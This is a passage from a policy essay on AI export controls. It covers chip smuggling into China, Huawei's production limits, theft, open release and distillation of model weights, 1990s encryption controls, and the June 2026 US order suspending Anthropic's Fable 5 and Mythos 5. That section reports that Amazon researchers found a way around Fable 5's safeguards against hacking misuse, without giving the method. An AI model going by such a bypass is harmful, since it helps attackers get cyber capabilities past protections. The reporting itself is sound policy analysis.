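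The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and was still in force as of December. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to China and to other countries that American regulations single out over national security, missiles or arms embargoes. They also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the US government sees a risk of diversion to China, although qualifying American companies operating there are exempt. Chips going anywhere in the world need a license if the exporter knows they will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s. Data centers already above it have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also formally repeals most of the diffusion rule, so no country tiers or national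 caps remain.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Estimates of smuggling have risen as evidence has accumulated. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China during 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The most detailed later estimate is *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It measures chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same processing performance. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected cases, Epoch estimates a total of between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's AI computing power.

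The upper end of that range is more than five times the lower end, because the estimate depends on how much smuggling goes undetected. Trade statistics offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but could have other causes. Grunewald also counts chips that Chinese companies rent and use remotely, and concludes that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

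A nuclear control system with losses on this scale would have failed completely. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly what a first bomb requires, so even a small leak can be enough. The damage from smuggled chips instead grows with their quantity. By the median estimate, all the chips smuggled into China through 2025 are equivalent to about 60 percent of those at one American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

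Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. Including Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips would raise that to between 7 and 8 percent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two separate estimates of China's total. One counted chips and access to foreign clouds and found about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other added up the work that Chinese AI services must be doing and found 2.8 million, though its author admits that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

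### What Huawei can make

Smuggling would matter less if China could make its own chips in quantity. In a study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, and its newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing performance of Nvidia's H100. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power.

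Two of the chokepoints explain most of this gap. Without advanced lithography machines, China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, and Epoch expects that difference to last through 2030. Memory is the more immediate limit. Huawei has relied on foreign HBM that it stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as China will make that year, its output would reach only about 11 percent.

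Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the computing capacity of Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia for Epoch. They counted and measured the rooftop cooling units, worked out how much heat these could remove, and from that estimated how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's sales record to judge which chips were probably installed. They estimated a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000. Only two other Chinese sites they examined are likely to match or slightly exceed this, yet it is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the world. Most of Horinger's chips are Ascend 910Cs, and a teardown of that model found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. One of China's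 largest AI data centers therefore probably depends on foreign manufacturing.

H100-equivalents measure theoretical performance, so they can understate or overstate the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. They don't account for Huawei's less mature software, which probably makes the real gap wider. They also leave out memory bandwidth, which limits many tasks more than processing speed does. Epoch thinks one version of the Ascend 950 may match Nvidia's B300 on bandwidth per dollar.

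Huawei designed the other version of the Ascend 950 mainly for running finished models. According to Epoch AI, it suits the stage in which a model processes a user's request, which depends less on memory bandwidth than generating the answer does. Answering users' requests is easier to spread over many weak chips than training a frontier model, which requires tens of thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. There is little evidence that China can do such training on its own hardware. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

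### Whether AI has an excludable input

Horowitz and Kahn argued in 2025 that chips cannot serve as the counterpart of uranium. They said an export cartel works only if its members control an input that others cannot get elsewhere, and that AI has no such input. They pointed to smuggling and expected China to learn to make advanced chips itself, since the controls give it a strong incentive. They also noted that better algorithms can make up for missing hardware, and that models slightly behind the frontier may be good enough for most commercial, criminal and military purposes.

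If "excludable" means that sellers can keep a good from a buyer, the evidence from Huawei counts against Horowitz and Kahn. After four years of export controls, Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, despite strong state support and a huge home market. Horowitz and Kahn are right that the suppliers' dominance is temporary, but on Epoch's projections it will last at least until the end of the decade. The controls also withhold a large amount of computing power. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

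Their argument about substitutes is harder to answer. With less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the best American models. McGuire replies that the controls were always going to take effect slowly. When a competitive model costs perhaps $500 million, McGuire's guess for DeepSeek's early 2025 effort, a state can pay for it and a few smuggled chips make a large difference. Each new generation of models needs more chips, so a fixed shortage should hurt more every year and the gap should widen. Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed McGuire and had supported the controls in 2022, put the gap in 2026 at three to six months. He doubted that such a short lead mattered, because a country that applies AI quickly could make up for it. McGuire agreed that applying AI quickly matters but thought it could not make up for a lead of 18 to 24 months.

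No such lead has appeared. The controls may still have slowed China, since nobody can observe how far it would have come with unlimited chips, and Chinese companies themselves name the shortage of computing power as a constraint. The controls have also never operated as designed. Until November 2026 Chinese companies could legally rent the chips they were not allowed to buy, and the US government twice reversed its decisions on which chips to let them buy. The record supports the claim that chip controls limit how much large-scale training and model serving a rival can do, but not that they can keep a rival from building a model of any particular ability. A training run like the one in the opening section, with ten thousand chips for about a hundred days, would use a small fraction of the chips smugglers have already delivered.

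Chip controls remain weak against small groups under the November rule. The rule still lets Chinese customers use 760 H100s at a single data center, which is far too few to train a frontier model but more than enough to run one. Sastry and colleagues advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. They accept that increasingly dangerous abilities will become possible at that scale as hardware and software improve, and they think chip controls mostly affect when others obtain a capability.

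Sastry and colleagues also find a limit to chip controls that has no nuclear parallel. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with moderate expertise can skip the training, which is the step that chip controls make difficult. Someone with a published bomb design still needs fissile material to build a bomb.

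## Model weights: controlling something that can be copied at no cost

Someone who steals enriched uranium leaves the owner with less of it, so the loss can show up in an inventory, and the thief can use the material in only one bomb. Copying a file of model weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. The copy works exactly as well as the original, and its holder can give out any number of further copies and still keep the file. Nobody can recall those copies or confirm that a holder who promised to delete the file has deleted every copy. Economists call such goods non-rival, because one person's use leaves no less for anyone else.

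Nuclear designs can also be copied. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch company, copied centrifuge designs that belonged to the European enrichment consortium Urenco. Pakistan still needed years of work and a large import operation before it could make weapons-grade uranium. Libya later bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from Khan's network, and gave them up after 2003 without ever having a working enrichment plant. Both countries had designs but still faced the expensive step of building enrichment capacity. Someone who steals model weights has no equivalent step left, because the training is already done.

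Copying also weakens the case for a suppliers' cartel. Buying an enrichment plant doesn't enable a country to quickly build and sell more of them, whereas anyone who receives model weights can give away copies. A single defection can therefore end the cartel's control permanently.

### What training, copying and running cost

Training the model from the earlier example, with 400 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens takes about 25 million chip-hours. The costs in the table are based on an H100 rental price of $2 an hour and exclude salaries, data and failed experiments.

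| | Hardware | Time | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 10,000 chips | A little over 100 days | $50 million |
| Copying the 800-gigabyte file | A 10-gigabit connection and a drive | 11 minutes | The price of the drive |
| Running one copy | 16 chips | As long as the user likes | $32 an hour |

A copied model needs chips mainly for their memory, because a chip can use the weights quickly only if they are in memory beside the processor. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the file alone fills ten of them. Each conversation needs some memory too, and servers usually hold eight chips, so in practice the model needs sixteen. Users can compress the file by storing each weight less precisely, though the model usually loses some quality. At half a byte per weight, the file takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on three or four H100s or, at a much slower speed, in a well-equipped desktop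 computer. Developers also publish much smaller models, some of which run on a personal device, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

The computing power the new holder needs depends on how much text the model will produce. Generating one token takes roughly 2 × *N* operations, and training on *D* tokens takes 6 × *N* × *D*, so training takes as much compute as generating 3 × *D* tokens, or 45 trillion in this example. A small group that wanted ten million tokens of help, about as much text as 80 novels, would need less than a four-millionth of the training compute. A company that served a trillion tokens a day would use as much compute as the whole training run every 45 days.

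A copied model offers the most value for its cost to someone who needs little output, such as a terrorist group. A rival state that steals the weights avoids the cost of training, but it still needs a great many chips to run the model across an economy or an army. Chip controls therefore limit what it can do with the stolen weights.

### Theft

The most valuable weights are those of models that companies have not released, and an outsider can get an exact copy only by stealing it. A state that steals weights has good reason to hide the theft and not share the file. Theft therefore mainly undermines efforts to hold back a rival. It also undermines efforts to stop terrorists if the thief, or a careless or disaffected employee, leaks the file.

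Limiting model weights to approved recipients does little to control them once one recipient passes on the files. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. Within about two weeks, someone had put the files on a public file-sharing network, and copies kept circulating after Meta asked websites to remove them. LLaMA was not dangerous, and Meta itself published the weights of its successor a few months later.

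Someone who steals a model's weights gets only the model as it stood on the day of the theft, while the owner goes on improving it. The thief also does not get the staff, data and research methods behind the next model. As with smuggled chips, a rival that wants to keep up has to keep stealing, and each attempt gives the owner another chance to catch the thief. A group that needs only one dangerous ability does not have to steal again, because the stolen model will still have that ability in ten years.

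### Open release

Openly releasing a model's weights involves no theft, is usually legal, and makes them available to everyone at once. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot announced its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and released the weights on July 27. A government that wanted to stop Kimi K3's capabilities from spreading had eleven days after the announcement to act.

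That government would have had to be China's, as it would for most of the capable open-weight models. Hedlin cites a British government estimate that the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by only four to seven months in hacking ability. An analysis in Lawfare adds that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released its GLM-5.2 openly the day after Washington restricted Anthropic's two models in June. It also reports that Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to many companies' models, and about 61 percent of usage among the top models there in 2026. The 61 percent figure probably overstates the Chinese share of the whole market, because OpenRouter's customers shop around between models and many large buyers go straight to OpenAI or Anthropic, but the increase does show that users will switch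 quickly.

Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, argues that because open releases have spread, export controls may buy time but can no longer decide who leads in AI. That claim is about rivalry between states. Open releases are a more serious problem when the aim is to keep small groups from getting a fixed level of capability, because a single release by any developer anywhere is enough to give it to them.

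### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, which are often better training material than ordinary text from the internet. The stronger model's weights never leave its owner's servers. Nothing in the nuclear field works this way. For example, a country that imports electricity from its neighbor's reactor learns nothing about enriching uranium.

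The result is a partial copy. The developer making it still needs its own starting model, chips and engineers, and the imitation may be good at some tasks and poor at others. Unlike with a well-hidden theft, the owner may notice the copying, because the questions arrive through customer accounts. But honest customers also send questions and keep the answers, so copying can be hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

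Distillation became a diplomatic issue in the summer of 2026. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using a platform designed to evade detection and relying on export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then warned of sanctions and placement on the Entity List, which subjects a company to American export restrictions. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* recounts both statements. The same accusations would apply if Moonshot had kept its weights secret, so they are a poor argument against open release itself.

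On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. AI companies everywhere do use it, often to make smaller versions of their own models. It is not itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict customers from using it to build competitors.

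Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up with American ones. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), Reuters quotes an unnamed American official who said that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. All three sources are anonymous, and each side's account suits its interests. The steady lag of some months is consistent with both accounts, because a developer would run somewhat behind whether it copied a leader or did similar research with fewer chips. If American companies cut off distillation almost completely, they would test the official's claim, since the gap should then widen if the claim is right.

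### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Export controls on intangible goods such as software have historically fared far worse than those on physical goods, according to *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026). The best-known case is encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. During the Cold War, the United States put encryption software on its munitions list so that its intelligence agencies could still read foreign messages.

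By the early 1990s ordinary businesses wanted encryption too, and the government settled on a limit based on key length. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. From 1992 companies could easily get permission to export mass-market software with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. The browser maker Netscape therefore made a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message from the weaker version in eight days using the spare time of about 120 workstations.

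Meanwhile, strong encryption had already spread abroad through PGP, a free program for encrypting email. The programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote it in 1991, and it soon appeared on the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges.

The rules also treated printed code differently from code on disk. The State Department let an engineer named Phil Karn export a textbook with encryption code printed in it, but not a floppy disk with the same code. Zimmermann's supporters took advantage of this by publishing PGP's source code as a book. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of legally exported pages and rebuilt the program from them.

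Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals court held by two votes to one that the export rules violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The majority objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion to refuse a license, set no firm deadline for decisions and provided no prompt review by a court. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. From then on, people could generally put encryption source code on the internet if they notified the government. That spring, another appeals court agreed in a different case that source code is protected speech, but it left the government more room to regulate what the code does.

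The controls did have an effect while they lasted. Netscape and other large companies obeyed them, so most people abroad used weak encryption for years, which is what an intelligence agency wants. In 2015, after the rules had ended, researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using weak, export-strength keys.

R Street Institute's *Model Panic* compares open-weight models with open-source cryptography, and asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only affects who can get it easily. In the 1990s, restrictions on cryptography only affected who could get it easily. That still helped intelligence agencies, which benefited from every foreigner who did not bother to find PGP. Such restrictions are much less useful against terrorists, who would make the effort to get the capability.

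In other ways, model weights are easier to control than encryption was. A competent programmer anywhere can write encryption software from a description of the method, but nobody can write down a frontier model's weights from a description of the model. Anyone without the file must pay for a training run or distill someone else's model, which means that far fewer people can supply a frontier model than could supply encryption in 1995. Encryption also ran on any office computer, whereas the largest models need servers that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The trick with the book would fail too, because at a thousand numbers to a page, the weights in the example would fill 400 million pages.

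### Whether weights are speech

The length of that book also matters in law, because the courts protected encryption code as something people read. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, builds on the difference between source code and weights. Programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, but weights work mainly as instructions for a machine, and no one learns anything by reading them.

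Another analysis in Lawfare reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and goes no further than necessary. The inference from expressive source material to protected speech is weak. A statistical table of every word in Shakespeare also comes from expressive activity, and it is hard to see why that alone would give it the protection of a play. The better argument for protection may be that researchers study and modify weights, and publish them as part of their scientific work.

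Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position between the two. A chatbot may express an opinion about the best Beatle that neither its developer nor its user shares, so its output is hard to understand as one person communicating with another. The article still allows that weights and outputs may have some First Amendment dimension, and that a court could strike down some laws about them. The encryption cases support this caution because they ended without a Supreme Court ruling and concerned source code, which is at the readable end of the range.

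In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court set out protections of this kind in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. It required a licensing board to decide quickly, to go to court itself if it wanted to ban a film, and to carry the burden of proof there. The encryption rules failed in Bernstein's case largely because they lacked similar safeguards.

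Licensing of this kind would require the government to publish criteria for what makes a model too dangerous to release, and to present evidence that a judge could examine, although much of the evidence about weapons is classified. Evaluators would also have to meet a deadline, when they may need months to find out what a model can do. But these are reasonable demands to make of anyone who wants to forbid a publication, and a system that met them would be less likely to be struck down in its first lawsuit. Rules against theft hardly raise the speech question, because requiring companies to guard their unpublished weights does not stop anyone from publishing.

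### Control before and after publication

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. This shifts the focus to the steps before publication. A developer needs chips to train a model and, if it relies on distillation, access to someone else's model. While the weights are unpublished, a government can require a license to export them and require the company to protect them. Its last opportunity to intervene is when the developer decides whether to publish.

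These points differ in who can use them. The United States can restrict chips and access to American models, which slows Chinese developers but does not determine what they release. Its authority over unpublished weights and over publication extends only to American companies. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that even the diffusion rule exempted published weights from its license requirement. A stricter rule would end open access because, as an article in Just Security points out, export controls would force developers to check their users' identities.

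The decision to publish the strongest open-weight models therefore lies largely with Beijing. In July 2026 the Chinese government was apparently considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models, according to Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. The same month Xi Jinping gave a speech that called for encouraging open source, which some observers took as settled policy. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes instead that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance development and security. Xi also called for security and "controllability" in the speech, and Chinese policy habitually insists on both goals even where they conflict. Chinese restrictions on releases would do more to keep dangerous abilities from small groups than any rule Washington could write alone.

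Governments keep some control over model weights even after publication. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that most users download weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that an American ban can reach all of these companies. The article argues that a ban would drive a dangerous model underground and make it unattractive to ordinary companies. It accepts that a ban would not reach facilities outside American jurisdiction, and proposes cooperation with China to close that gap. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) likewise expects people to get around any single control, and suggests using several, including restrictions that apply when users run a model.

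Such measures could sharply cut a model's commercial use and make a large model harder to run for amateurs who have to rent the hardware. They would do little to stop a group that downloaded the weights before the ban and owns a server.

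## When does using a model remotely count as an export?

Most users of frontier models have hosted access and never receive the weights. Export law developed around transfers, such as a centrifuge part leaving a port or an engineer handing over a design. If someone in Toronto uses a model hosted in the United States to check code, only the answer leaves the country, not the weights.

Using a model remotely is similar to buying reactor fuel. The buyer gets an enrichment plant's product without the plant, and the supplier's controls apply to the fuel. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things a government might try to control in a hosted model: the weights, the dangerous content the model can produce, and any access to the running model. The weights correspond roughly to the enrichment plant and the dangerous content to the fuel. Access, which the US government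 tried to control in June 2026, has no obvious nuclear counterpart.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to S&P Global (2026), it told federal agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" for early access. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that the White House disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

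A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and anyone could use it. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners who used it to defend software.

On the evening of Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, Anthropic needed a license before it could export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". A foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered many users inside the United States and some of Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil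 penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including the American companies using Mythos 5 for defense.

The government's reasons emerged later. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein reports that, according to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. Sacks considered the bypass serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model.

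By contrast, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow and said it had turned up only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with this kind of weakness, developers could hardly release anything new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several less capable models had found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate an attack on one of them, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5.

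Anthropic ran these tests itself, in a dispute about its own product, and the government has published no evidence contradicting them. If the results are right, the order denied foreigners only what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both passed Anthropic's test. GPT-5.5 stayed available throughout, and *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) treats this inconsistency as the main flaw in the government's position. Lutnick could not have shut off Kimi K2.7 by sending Moonshot a letter.

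On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a license to organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Access for anyone else still required a license, and nothing changed for Fable 5. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Mythos 5 therefore came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards. This makes sense if the main concern is who the users are, because Anthropic could name every organization that had Mythos 5 but knew far less about the public using Fable 5. Nuclear suppliers also license sales to named recipients.

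The department withdrew the requirement for both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give the government early access to its most capable future models and their safeguards, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote that the government had been ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

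In practice the license requirement worked like a product recall, leading to a repair and a promise of testing, neither of which has much to do with users' nationality. Anthropic still divides its users into the public and approved partners. In September it released Fable 5.1 to everyone but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

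### The legal case for controlling access

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The Bureau of Industry and Security had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The letters take effect at once, without public comment. Kessler told Congress that they do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented, though it finds nothing new in the use of one.

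Such a letter needs other legal authority, and Lutnick cited two. One is a rule that lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using the rule against every foreign person in every country. Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence uses the models would serve, and it is hard to see how the rule covers ordinary users in countries such as Canada.

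Lutnick also relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the export regulations. That section allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, a description that fits a new AI model more naturally. The act also sets out an interagency process, with public notice, for identifying such technologies. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had followed that process. Kessler later acknowledged that there had been no interagency review and said that the law did not require one.

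Even if both authorities are sound, they apply only to exports of controlled items, so the government must show that the model is a controlled item and that the user receives it. Mayer Brown says the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information needed for some other item, and Lutnick did not name one.

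It is harder to determine whether the user receives anything controlled. For foreign users inside the United States, the deemed-export rule covers only a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a conversation with Fable 5 releases neither. In a 2016 rule, the bureau explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that merely potential access is not one because it reveals nothing about the underlying technology. A user of Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or source code. For users abroad, the government could instead claim that Anthropic had sent the model out of the country, although the model had not moved.

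The bureau has also advised, in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions ever since, and Mayer Brown reported at the end of June that they were still on the bureau's website.

The government could reply that remote access releases a model a little at a time, because users may be able to distill it. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering object code, the form of a program that computers run and people cannot easily read. A skilled engineer can recover source code from object code, slowly and inefficiently, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make answering a question a release if the possibility of reverse engineering does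 not have that effect for sharing object code.

This comparison is persuasive for foreign users inside the United States. It is less persuasive for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export, although those users do not receive the model's object code either. Distillation also takes a huge number of questions, whereas Lutnick's order applied to even a single question from anyone.

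Rozenshtein raises the theory that a model's answers could themselves be the controlled technology, which would avoid the problem of release. Some tools for cyberattacks are already subject to export controls, and an answer explaining how to build one would reach the user in full. A separate article in Just Security concludes that frontier models can probably generate controlled technical information already. It also explains that existing rules handle this badly because they are designed for discrete transfers of fixed information between known parties. A model writes new text on demand for people who may be anonymous, and a developer cannot apply for a license for an answer that does not exist yet.

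The developer can, however, filter the answers. On this theory, whether a developer may serve foreigners depends on how well its filters work, which is what Anthropic and the government were really arguing about in June. This is the most promising of the theories because it targets the answers, which are what do the damage. It would support an order to block certain kinds of answer. It gives much weaker support to Lutnick's order, which covered all uses of both models and so would have blocked even harmless requests, such as a German user asking for a cake recipe.

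The Treasury Department's sanctions powers reach services more easily, and its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the statute behind those powers forbids controls on "informational materials", and according to the Harvard Law Review, Fable 5's answers arguably qualify.

### The bill and the lawsuit

Before the June order, Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly let the bureau require licenses for remote access to controlled items as well as for exporting them. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025, saying that existing law does not explicitly address remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025). The House passed its bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring (2026), and Latham & Watkins notes that it then went to the Senate Banking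 Committee. It was still pending on June 25, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau lacks this power today. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislatures sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has. The advisory opinions are stronger evidence because the bureau itself described the limits of its authority in them.

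The bill's supporters were thinking mainly of rented chips. According to Baker McKenzie's summary, the bill would extend existing controls to remote access when use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Passing it would not automatically bring chatbots under export control, because the bureau would still have to establish that a hosted model is a controlled item.

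The bureau restricts remote use of chips by regulating the hardware. The January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the buyer to screen its customers to keep out unauthorized remote users. The November rule covers the chips in data centers that serve Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster, it also applies when a data center acquires its chips for permitted uses and later takes on Chinese customers above the threshold. Under both rules the licensed item is a chip, which someone has to ship, so the bureau does not need to claim that remote use is an export.

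The courts never ruled on the June order. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the department had exceeded its powers under the export control statute. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

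The government can therefore try the same thing again. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if companies do not follow the path in the June executive order. Companies are much less free to refuse a voluntary review when refusing may bring a worldwide license requirement. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government uses such blunt tools because it lacks a standard process for assessing a model's risks and lacks proportionate remedies.

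### China's answer

China took the opposite position on October 16, 2026, when its commerce and science ministries published for comment a draft revision of the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The draft would add 23 AI technologies. In an interview published as Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Installing a restricted model abroad would therefore count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or a direct connection to the company's servers would not. Approval for installation abroad would be automatic in lower-risk cases, such as when a company uses its own overseas cloud.

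The draft also exempts lightweight versions of a model that run on the user's own device. Some weights then leave China, so the exemption cannot follow from the ministry's test. It presumably reflects a judgment that a model small enough for a phone or laptop poses little risk.

China's rule is much easier to apply than Lutnick's order, because a company knows where it has installed its models and doesn't have to check anyone's nationality. It also suits Chinese companies that sell access to their models abroad. The spokesperson justified the new controls partly by the danger that non-state groups could obtain AI that writes malicious code. But the export rule does not stop such a group from getting that code from a hosted Chinese model, since the group doesn't need to import the model to use it. Preventing this is left to the developer's safeguards and other laws.

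### Three cases compared

The table compares the June order, the American rules that apply without such an order, and the Chinese draft as it would apply to a restricted model.

| | June 2026 order | American rules otherwise | Chinese draft |
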